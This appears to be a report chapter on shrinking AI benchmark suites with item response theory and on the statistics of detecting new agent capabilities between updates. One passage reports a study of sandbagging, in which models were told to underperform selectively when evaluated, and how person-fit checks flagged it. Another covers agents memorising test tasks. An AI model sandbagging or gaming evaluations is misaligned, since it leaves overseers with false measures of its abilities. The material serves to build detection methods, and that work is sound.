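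Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, estimate how many questions a suite needs and then pick that many at random. They start with full results from seven models. For each suite size, a program draws 10,000 random suites and records the largest error in any of the seven models' scores on each suite. It then finds the error that 95% of the suites stay below. The program stops increasing the size when a further step would reduce this error by less than one point. This method selected 1,500 questions for MMLU and 400 of the 1,319 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

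The stopping rule depends on the step size, which was 500 questions for MMLU and 100 for GSM8K. A smaller step gains less, so the program would stop earlier. A tester who wants errors below a fixed limit should set that limit directly.

The suite from Das and colleagues had an average error of 0.44 points on MMLU, compared with 5.26 for the published *tinyBenchmarks* suite on the same seven models. The difference is partly because the Das suite has 15 times as many questions. Still, 5.26 is well above the two points that Polo and colleagues found, and the *tinyBenchmarks* error for one model reached 17 points.

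Das and colleagues also checked models they hadn't used to choose the suite size, and most errors stayed small. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 54.2% on the small suite and 62.4% on the full one. For the uncompressed version, the two scores differed by less than two points. A small suite that is accurate for one version of a model can therefore be much less accurate for a modified version.

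### A year's worth of testing in 52 days

Most of this work tests separate language models on short questions. She and Lin instead used their 574 runs of Meta's changing data-analysis agent, in which an automated grader had marked each of the 519 answers pass or fail.

They split the runs by date. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration, which set the difficulties and other values, and the 287 runs from the remaining 24 days as the test. A random split would have let the methods learn from versions of the agent later than the ones they were tested on.

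She and Lin then estimated each later run's full score from only some of the questions and compared the estimate with the real score. For the fixed suite, they sorted the questions by difficulty under the one-parameter model, divided the list into equal bands, one for each place in the suite, and took the middle question from each band. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
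|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed, spread over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing that modelled several abilities was the most accurate method at all three sizes. Adaptive testing with a single ability did badly on small suites. At 50 questions, its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random selection and 3.28 for the fixed suite. The grouping methods from *tinyBenchmarks* did worse than random selection with 200 or more questions. According to She and Lin, this may be because successive versions of one agent show fewer distinct patterns of success than hundreds of different models do, which would make the groups less meaningful.

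They also tried reusing old results. If the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed a question in the past week, they skipped the question and assumed the same result. When this left only 20% of the questions to run, the error was 7.36 points, although the runs were still ranked fairly accurately. This method is especially unsuited to finding new abilities, because it assumes that the agent still can't do what it couldn't do last week.

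Meta's developers ended up using the fixed suites, with 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, even though the best adaptive method was more accurate. They could build a fixed suite once, run all its questions at the same time and know in advance how much work it would take. Because every version of the system answered the same questions, they could also see which results had changed.

She and Lin next used the same fixed suite on 299 runs from five other families of agents with different scaffolds, tools and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, slightly above the 1.40 on the original agent and below the 1.86 from random selection. But the results varied by family. With 50 questions, the fixed suite's error on the smallest family was 5.54 points, compared with 4.20 for random selection.

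Calibrating on a single day of history, with 14 runs, gave an error of 1.41 points at 200 questions, about the same as calibrating on four weeks, with 287 runs. She and Lin think this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day.

Meta already had those runs, but the company with monthly updates would have to pay $14,700 for 14 full runs at $1,050 each. A suite of 50 tasks would save it $945 a month compared with the full 500, so the company would take about 16 months to recover the cost of calibration. A random sample or the ratings from Bean and colleagues would suit it better, at least until it had built up a history of runs.

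She and Lin advise recalibrating after material changes to the agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, or after lasting shifts in results on individual questions. They also recommend an occasional full run to check the estimates. Under this advice, the company would have to recalibrate after at least three of its five updates (the further training, the browser and the new scaffold). It would then need new full runs just when it had hoped to rely on the small suite.

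A low average error also doesn't show whether the suite would detect a jump in capability. She and Lin didn't measure missed changes or false alarms at a decision threshold, and they list this as future work.

### Whether IRT beats a random sample

In Meta's data, the fixed suite improved on random selection by 0.39 points at 200 questions and by 0.19 at 300. These margins are small enough to raise doubts about the whole approach, because a company could run a few more random questions instead of using statistics to choose them.

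The number of extra random questions needed depends on the size of the suite. Interpolating between the sizes that She and Lin tested suggests that it would take about 260 random questions to match the fixed suite of 200, and about 85 to match the fixed suite of 50. With the best adaptive method, 200 questions are worth about 330 random ones. The 35 extra questions needed to match the fixed suite of 50 would cost almost nothing on a chat benchmark, but about $14,000 a round if they were three-hour agent tasks at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

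*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports worse results, using 12 models and 29,309 questions. The study ranked the models on a subset of the questions and compared that ranking with the one from the full set. When the subset was the 1,000 most informative questions, chosen by Fisher information in the usual way, about 84% of the pairs of models were in the same order as in the full ranking, compared with about 94% for 1,000 random questions.

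The usual method calculates each question's information at a single ability level, but a question that is informative at one level can be useless at another. At the strongest model's level, 88% of the questions carried almost no information. Mandujano Reyes therefore averaged the information over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty. This raised the figure for 1,000 questions to about 93%, but neither method reliably beat random selection at any size from 50 to 1,000 questions.

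Mandujano Reyes points out that almost any reasonable sample would reproduce the full ranking, because that ranking came from the same fitted model that scored the small suites. An outside ranking, such as one based on people's preferences, would be harder for random samples to match and might favour careful selection. The full ranking was also uncertain, since only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be separated with 95% confidence.

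Random sampling is also riskier than selection, because a tester draws only one sample and it may be a bad one. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, drew random suites 100 times for each test on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Ndzomga used rank correlation to measure how well each suite preserved the ranking of agents. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and about 0 means an unrelated one. The random suites averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.59 to 0.91. A suite of medium-difficulty tasks, chosen by a fixed rule, averaged 0.90.

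On this evidence, careful selection is worthwhile when the suite is a very small part of the benchmark or each task is expensive to run. When the suite covers a large share of the benchmark, a random sample does nearly as well. Anyone who already has past results can improve the sample with little extra work by spreading it across difficulty levels.

### Safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. Here "ability" mostly means a tendency to respond safely, such as by refusing a harmful request. They fitted the IRT model on some language models, then checked whether a small suite ranked ten others in the same order as the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits.

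On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Using six prompts shortens the test by 99.9%, but 38 random prompts reached 0.93, so the reduction reflects how repetitive the benchmark is more than how precise six answers can be.

Adaptive selection did no better than random selection on two of the six benchmarks. On HarmBench, the two did equally well. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection failed to reach 0.90 even with 3,000 of the 11,435 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest first checking how much discrimination varies among the questions, because adaptive selection needs a few that discriminate unusually well. This check is only a rough guide, since SafetyBench looked like a good candidate by this measure.

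The biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons, was the benchmark closest to a test of dangerous ability. Reaching 0.90 took 78 of its 1,273 questions, while 78 random questions reached 0.86.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern on eight benchmarks. With about ten questions, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% less error than random selection on three of the benchmarks. By 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five. The results also favor separate suites for separate abilities. When the study spread the questions meant for truthfulness across a single pooled test, the rank correlation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

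Both studies tested models on single prompts and answers, not as agents. They also compared different models, which usually differ more from each other than two monthly versions of the same agent do.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for benchmarks of short questions 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction it found was 2- to 3.5-fold, in work by Ndzomga.

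Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This range follows from the formula for Fisher information, in which *P*(1 − *P*) is highest, at 0.25, when an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%. On seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had too few tasks of medium difficulty (4 of 65) to make a suite.

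| Benchmark and source | Full size | Small suite | Times smaller | What the suite estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Polo and colleagues | About 14,000 | 100 | 140 | Score |
| MMLU, Das and colleagues | 14,042 | 1,500 | 9 | Score |
| Meta's agent, She and Lin | 519 | 200 | 2.6 | Score |
| Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga | 300 | 95 | 3.2 | Ranking |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ndzomga | 89 | 39 | 2.3 | Ranking |

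Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks' original sizes. The precision of an estimate depends largely on how many questions the tester runs, and much less on what share of the benchmark they make up. Using 100 questions cuts MMLU 140-fold but Online Mind2Web only threefold, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks. Agent benchmarks are small because each task is expensive to write and run, so their designers have already left out most of the repetition that makes MMLU easy to shrink.

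Success on one agent task is also a poor predictor of success on another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. Chance also affects these correlations, since most of the results came from a single attempt.

A new scaffold also makes an agent's scores harder to predict from a small suite. In Ndzomga's tests, with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained an average of 90% of the variation in scores when some of the earlier agents had used the same scaffold, and 65% when none had. The rankings were almost as accurate with a new scaffold, with about 90% of pairs of agents still in the right order.

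A ranking can show that June's agent is better than the reference checkpoint, but not that it has passed 60%, the level at which the company would need stronger safeguards. Ndzomga advises against using the reduced suites for claims about absolute ability. The 90% figure also overstates how reliable the ranking is for two versions of one agent, because their scores are close together and close pairs are the easiest to put in the wrong order.

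Hugging Face's figure of a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction isn't a hard limit. Ndzomga chose the 30% to 70% band partly because it would remove about half the tasks, and didn't look for the smallest suite that would work. In Meta's data, cutting 519 questions to 50, about a tenfold reduction, gave an average error of about 3.3 points. A tester who can accept that error can shrink an agent benchmark much further than Hugging Face did. Tests in which the agent trains models are harder to shrink, and Hugging Face found no general method for them.

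The filter may also reduce cost by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of tasks. Ndzomga assumed that every task costs the same, but agents spend the most on tasks they can't solve, and the filter removes the ones that nearly all earlier agents failed. Those tasks are also where a new ability would be most likely to show.

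## Where small suites fail to show a new capability

A company that runs a small suite every month and sees no change will usually conclude that its agent has gained no dangerous ability. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The score on the small suite follows the score on the full evaluation.
2. The score on the full evaluation follows the ability that the company is worried about.
3. Both of these stay true after the agent changes.

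The studies of small suites mostly tested systems similar to the ones used to build the suite. An agent that has just gained a new ability may be quite different from those systems.

### Systems stronger than the ones used for calibration

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from a small suite, using 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. In the ordinary test, they calibrated each method on a random 75% of the models and estimated the scores of the rest. In a harder test, they calibrated on the weaker half and estimated the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

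| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| IRT mixture from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

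The plain average doesn't use data from earlier models, so it works about as well on stronger models as on similar ones. The regressions are fitted on earlier models to convert a set of answers into a full score. They were the most accurate methods on similar models and among the least accurate on stronger ones. Asking four times as many questions barely helped, because most of the error came from the conversion. The IRT mixture lost much less accuracy on stronger models, but it was no longer more accurate than the plain average.

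A newer method has the same weakness. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chose questions that predict the full score well without duplicating each other, then fitted a regression that also uses pairs of questions. With suites a tenth the size of each benchmark, the average error was 1.5 points on models similar to those used for calibration, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. When the method was calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points, while the random sample's rose only to 3.1. Its rank correlation with the full benchmark also fell from 0.95 to 0.65, while the random sample's stayed at about 0.88.

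Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole families of models, such as all the Qwen models, and the error stayed at 1.5 points. So error was a problem mainly for models well above the calibration range, rather than for models from unfamiliar developers.

The last method in the table copes better because it corrects itself. It predicts the new system's result on every question from the way earlier systems did on that question, and uses the predictions only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard suite:

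$$\hat{s} = \bar{y}_{suite} + (\bar{p}_{all} - \bar{p}_{suite})$$

Here *ȳ* is the system's actual score on the suite, and the two *p̄* terms are its average predicted scores on the whole benchmark and on the suite. Suppose the company's agent solves 70% of a 50-task suite, and the predictions average 68% on the suite and 64% on all 500 tasks. The suite looks four points easier than the whole benchmark, so the estimate is 66%. A jump in the actual score raises the estimate directly. Zhang and colleagues found that this estimate beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger models, though it reduced the error by only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. The method also needs a randomly chosen suite, so the company would have to give up careful selection.

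Both experiments leave a wide gap between the calibration models and the test models. Most monthly updates would be smaller than that, so the small suites should work well for those months.

### Why a low average error can hide a jump

A simplified regression shows how a method can be accurate in ordinary months and badly wrong after a jump. Suppose the true scores of the company's past versions vary around 50% with a standard deviation of three points, and chance moves the score on a 50-task suite by about seven points. Most of the movement in the suite's score is then noise, and a regression fitted to those versions learns to discount it. The best weight to put on the suite's movement is

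$$w = \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 7^2} \approx 0.16$$

For ordinary versions, the regression reduces the typical error from seven points to less than three. But if an update takes the agent from 50% to 70%, the agent will score about 70% on the small suite and the regression will estimate about 53%. A company that runs the full evaluation only when the estimate changes by at least five points would not run it. The regressions that Zhang and colleagues tested weight each question separately, but they also pull estimates towards past scores, so they probably underrate stronger systems in the same way.

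The average error over ordinary versions would not reveal this. She and Lin measured an average error of 1.40 points over 287 later runs of Meta's agent. If the estimate for one more run had been wrong by 20 points, the average would have risen by less than 0.1. A company can protect itself at no cost by checking the raw suite score as well as the estimate, and by holding back its strongest past versions and testing its method on them.

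### Suites that an agent has nearly mastered

If the agent already passes 48 of the 50 tasks in a suite, its score can rise by at most four percentage points. A trigger set at a five-point rise can then never go off, however much the agent improves.

A suite chosen for medium difficulty can also miss a new capability, because it leaves out the hardest tasks. Suppose the filter that Ndzomga proposes removes 300 of the company's 500 tasks, including 150 that nearly every past version failed. An update that lets the agent solve 60 of those 150 would raise the score on the full set by 12 points and leave the suite's score unchanged. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks out of date, and recommends a full run when pass rates on them rise suddenly.

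The full evaluation can also run out of hard tasks. If an agent succeeds more than half the time on even the longest tasks, METR's fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data. METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview.

For example, suppose the longest tasks take an expert 16 hours, and each doubling of an agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success on them by 1.8. An agent with a 32-hour horizon would solve about 64% of these tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 76%. On a test with ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add roughly one success, which could easily be luck.

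IRT can recover some of the lost detail. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but Spagliardi and colleagues still found large differences among them. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart in estimated ability. These differences depend on rare failures, however. In a suite of 50 prompts, the first model would fail about two and the second would almost certainly fail none. When a system passes every prompt, its answers set no upper limit on its ability, so the estimate depends on the tester's starting assumption.

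*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers a way to postpone the point at which models reach a suite's maximum score. It removes questions from the difficulty levels that have too many, so that the remaining ones are spread evenly from easiest to hardest. A suite built this way leaves some room for scores to rise, but only as much as the full benchmark does.

### A new skill in one kind of task

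Suppose the company gives its agent a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable code. The agent's success rate on tasks that involve finding security flaws in compiled programs rises from 5% to 60%. Its results on all other tasks stay the same, and its overall score rises by two points.

A 55-point rise in one family of tasks raises the total by two points if the family makes up 2/55, or 3.6%, of the test. That is 18 of the company's 500 tasks. A random suite of 100 would contain 3.6 of them on average, and about one suite in ten would contain at most one. A suite of 50 would contain 1.8 on average, and about one in seven would contain none.

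Even a 100-task suite with a proportional share of the tasks that test the new capability would rise by only two points, and chance alone can move its score by about five. The full evaluation does little better if the company reads only the total, since chance could also produce ten extra successes in 500 attempts. The suite can therefore follow the full score closely while neither score shows the new capability.

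How often small suites miss a new capability depends on how closely different abilities move together. METR calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%.

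A single score that combines different abilities can also hide changes that offset each other. In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model will answer harmless requests that look harmful. An update that made a model stricter could raise one score, lower the other and leave the average unchanged.

And if the full evaluation has no tasks that use an ability, no suite drawn from it can reveal that ability.

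### Questions that change when the agent does

Testers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from earlier systems, and an update can change both. A system that gains a web browser, for example, can look up answers that used to require obscure knowledge, while a logic puzzle stays as hard as it was.

If the suite contains several of the questions that became easier, the IRT model will attribute the new successes to higher general ability and predict improvement on tasks where the browser doesn't help. If it contains none of them, the estimate will not reflect the gain.

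There is little direct evidence on how much question difficulties shift when an agent gets new tools. The closest large study changed the questions instead of the systems. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models to the results of just over 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven.

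The study put the languages on a common scale using the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between them, then checked whether each remaining question had become harder or easier than the overall difference between the languages would explain. Compared with English, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly. For a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer on these shifted questions changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

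Translation changed the questions' order of difficulty less than their order of discrimination. On a scale where 1 means that every language ranks the questions identically, agreement on the mathematics problems was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. This also affected the small suites. Dhar and colleagues chose half the MMLU questions using results in one language, then used those questions to rank models in another. The rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 with the one-parameter model, which uses only difficulty, and 0.78 with the two-parameter model, which also uses discrimination.

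Translation is only a rough stand-in for a new tool or memory, and the study used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. But its results fit Meta's, in which a suite chosen to cover a range of difficulty, using the one-parameter model, stayed accurate on most other families of agents. A company that wants to reuse a suite through several updates should probably choose tasks by difficulty and ignore discrimination.

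To check every task for a shift, the company would need repeated attempts by both the old and the new agent. Eight attempts by each agent at 500 tasks come to 8,000 rollouts, or $16,800 at the company's price of $2.10 per rollout. Running the full evaluation once and comparing the result with the suite's estimate costs $1,050. This will show whether the changes matter, though not which tasks changed.

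### Agents that remember the test

An agent tested monthly on a fixed suite, with six attempts at each task, would try each task 72 times in a year. If its memory persists across tests, it can store what worked.

Remembered answers raise the score without making the agent more capable at anything else, so they cause false alarms. They can also hide a real gain later. If the agent has memorized 20 of the 50 tasks, only the other 30 can show an improvement, and staff used to rising scores may dismiss a real one.

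The main protection, as with February's memory, is to test a snapshot of the agent and delete it afterwards, which costs little beyond storage. But the company also has to keep the test transcripts out of its training data, because clearing an agent's memory doesn't change its weights. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 language models had learned enough about widely published personality questionnaires to identify the trait each question measures, and could often choose answers that would produce a requested score. An agent with a web browser might also find a public benchmark's solutions online during the test.

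Running the suite again with an empty memory costs another $105 for 50 tasks. The gap between the two scores includes both real learning and remembered answers, so the company needs some new tasks to separate them. If memory raises the agent's score from 50% to 62% on the old suite, but only from 50% to 55% on equally difficult tasks it has never seen, about five points of the rise are useful learning and the other seven come from remembered answers.

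Rotating the questions makes them harder to memorize. The company could divide its 500 tasks into ten sets of 50 and use a different set each month, so each task comes up only once in ten months. Some sets will be harder than others, though, so a change in the score could come from the tasks rather than the system. Running the reference checkpoint on each month's set as well solves this, and raises the cost of a round from $105 to $210.

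Another option is to test agents on altered copies of old tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes rewording a task, renaming the equipment in it, shifting its dates or adding irrelevant details. An agent that can really do the task should do about as well on the altered copy. The proposal has no test results yet. Also, an agent that has stored a general method for solving the task, rather than its answer, would pass both versions.

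New tasks are the safest choice and by far the most expensive. A human baseline for 25 seven-hour tasks like those in GDPval would cost $17,500 at $100 an hour, not including pay for writing and grading them. The company could run its full evaluation more than 16 times for that money, so it makes sense to save new tasks for when the old ones have leaked or become too easy.

### Reserve tasks, separate suites and unusual answers

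A company can guard against ceilings by adding a reserve of tasks that its agent has never solved. Suppose there are 20, and the agent has a 1% chance of solving each. It will solve two or more in fewer than 2% of rounds. If an update raises its chance to 20% per task, it will solve two or more about 93% of the time. So a company that runs the full evaluation whenever the agent solves two or more would catch most jumps of that size, with few false alarms.

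This is consistent with Ndzomga's results, in which suites made up of the hardest tasks gave the worst rankings of agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.91 for medium-difficulty tasks. Those suites ranked agents poorly because the hardest tasks can't separate agents that all fail them, but a reserve only has to show when one agent stops failing.

The cost of reserve tasks depends on what the agent does when it is stuck. At $2.10 a rollout, 20 reserve tasks add $42 to a round. On the three-hour tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it failed, so a reserve of 20 would cost about $13,000. The company also has to check that the tasks are possible, because agents can keep failing a broken task however capable they become.

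For narrow skills, the company can look at each family of tasks separately. If a 100-task suite contains four of the tasks on security flaws, the agent with the decompiler would solve at least two of them 82% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the old agent. But if the company watched 28 families, each with a 1.4% rate of false alarms, it would get at least one false alarm in about a third of its rounds. It could check an alarm in the security family by running all 18 of that family's tasks for $38. The old agent would solve about one and the new agent about 11.

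Running the whole family of tasks every time would be safer for the most dangerous abilities. Three families of 18 tasks would cost $113 a round. Running all 28 families this way would be the full evaluation, so the company has to decide in advance which abilities worry it most.

Someone also has to check that the tasks in a family measure the same ability. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 medical questions on each of 11 topics and kept only 645 of the 1,100 after removing those that didn't measure the same ability as the rest of their topic. Only 31 of the 100 questions on communication skills remained.

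A further check needs no extra rollouts. Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a set of answers is, given the test taker's overall ability. Examiners use them to look for cheating and careless answers. The usual one starts from

$$\ell = \sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln P_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - P_i)\,\right]$$

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *P* is the chance of success that the IRT model predicts. The tester subtracts the expected value of this sum and divides by its standard deviation, and a very negative result means an unlikely pattern. For example, an agent might have predicted chances of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% on four tasks. Solving the two easy ones and failing the others has a probability of 52%. Solving only the two hard ones has a probability of 0.04%, though the score is two out of four in both cases.

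*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this on sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than in normal use. The researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the models were told to be cautious only about one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of these selective cases. A model that was equally cautious about everything could still look normal, and detecting it required comparing its results with earlier ones.

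A new skill should also produce surprising answers, because the agent starts solving tasks predicted to be too hard for it. But in a suite of 100 tasks, a few surprises may barely change the person-fit statistic. Suppose the agent with the decompiler solves two of the four security tasks, each with a predicted chance of 5%, and the other 96 tasks have predicted chances of 20% or 80%. The two successes shift the statistic by only about one standard deviation. With the same 10% threshold, the person-fit check would flag the agent a little over a third of the time, so looking at the four tasks directly works much better. Person-fit is more useful when the company doesn't know how to group its tasks, or when surprises are scattered across many families.

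AI testers almost always estimate ability from the same answers they use to calculate the statistic. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that the statistic then doesn't follow the standard bell curve, so textbook cut-offs give the wrong rate of false alarms. The sandbagging study avoided this by setting its threshold from the results of 171 models. A company with a dozen past versions of one agent would be basing a 10% threshold on the one or two most extreme results.

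## How large a change a repeated test can detect

The company's agent solved 250 of its 500 tasks before release. If a later version solves 262, the agent may have improved, or the higher score may be due to chance. To tell which, the company needs to know how much the score varies when the agent hasn't changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate this for AI tests, using methods that other sciences have long applied to experiments.

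### Standard error, false alarms and power

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* tasks,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a 50% success rate, this is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.2 points with 500.

The difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the company tests the old version on one random set of 100 tasks and the new version on another, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points.

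The company then chooses how big a difference to treat as a real change. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which is 13.9 points here, produces false alarms in 5% of repeat tests of an agent that hasn't changed.

Power is the chance that the test reveals a change that did happen. If the true rise is exactly 13.9 points, bad luck will push the measured rise below the threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true rise has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This gives the minimum detectable change:

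$$MDC = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{diff} \approx 2.8 \times SE_{diff}$$

With 100 tasks, the agent's score could rise by 19.8 points, from 50% to almost 70%, and the company would still miss the change one time in five. With 500 tasks, it would miss a rise of 8.9 points equally often. Solving 262 of the 500 tasks instead of 250 is a rise of 2.4 points, which luck could easily produce.

The 5% covers both rises and falls in the score. A company that worries only about new abilities can apply the whole 5% to rises, which lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to about 2.5.

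### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

A random set of tasks may be easier than usual, and an agent may do better than usual on the tasks it gets. Miller separates these two kinds of luck. If the agent attempts each task *K* times, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

$$\frac{V_{tasks} + V_{runs}/K}{n}$$

where *V*<sub>tasks</sub> is how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is the average variance from luck on a single attempt. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A second attempt at every task then cuts the variance by a third, and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

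Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across setups, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens both times. It then worded its plan slightly differently in each run, searched different places and fixed the bug in only one run.

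They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Running each version nine times would cost the company $18,900, at $1,050 a run.

Luck matters even more when an agent has only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing of agent and model 52 times. Moving to a larger model clearly improved the average result, but when they compared one run on each model, the smaller model came out ahead 28% of the time.

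### When the choice of tasks matters

More attempts at each task reduce the luck in the runs, but not the luck in the choice of tasks. Luck in the choice of tasks matters only if the company wants to know whether the agent got better at a wider kind of work, rather than just at these particular tasks.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training. Each version attempted each of 104 banking-support tasks 20 times. The success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, a gain of 14.5 points, with a reported standard error of 1.2 points. Random variation between runs would by itself produce a standard error of about that size. The standard error would be about 4.5 points if the 104 tasks were treated as a sample of all such work and the two scores' standard errors were combined as if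 they came from separate samples. The 14.5-point gain is convincing with either standard error, but a five-point gain would be convincing only as a claim about those 104 tasks.

### Giving both versions the same tasks

A task that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one. If both attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. With a correlation *r* between the two versions' results, the standard error of the difference is

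$$SE_{diff} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the paired difference is √(25 + 25 − 35), or 3.9 points. Pairing reduces the minimum detectable change from 19.8 points to 10.9 with 100 tasks, and from 8.9 to 4.9 with 500 tasks, without adding rollouts.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic but fairly high for single attempts, since even two runs of an unchanged agent give different results on some tasks. The results from Bjarnason and colleagues imply a correlation between identical runs of about 0.74 for Devstral 2 in one scaffold, and only about 0.50 for DeepSWE-Preview in the other. An update that changes which tasks are hard for the agent would lower the correlation further. At a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable change with 100 tasks is 14 points.

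Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions. The example contains an arithmetic error in the pairing step, and Miller's formula gives 727.

The company can also compare the versions by counting the tasks whose results changed, a method called McNemar's test. Suppose the new version solves 13 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 4 that the old one solved. If the agent hadn't really changed, each of those 17 switches would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would then happen 4.9% of the time, so this nine-point rise is just statistically significant at the 5% level. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the test to a stricter outcome, whether an agent solves a task on every attempt.

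### Running the frozen reference many times

The company can run the reference checkpoint many times once and reuse the results every month. Miller's formula allows a different number of attempts for each version:

$$MDC = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + V_{old}/K_{old} + V_{new}/K_{new}}{n}}$$

*V*<sub>old</sub> and *V*<sub>new</sub> measure how much each version's results vary by chance between runs, and ω² measures how unevenly the update changes the agent's chances across tasks. The table uses ω² = 0 for the paired rows, which is right if the company cares only about these tasks. It uses 0.075 for both *V*<sub>old</sub> and *V*<sub>new</sub>, which gives a correlation of 0.7 between single attempts.

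| Comparison, near a 50% success rate | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version, one attempt | 19.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Same tasks, one attempt | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Same tasks, reference run ten times | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Same tasks, both versions run ten times | 3.4 | 1.5 |

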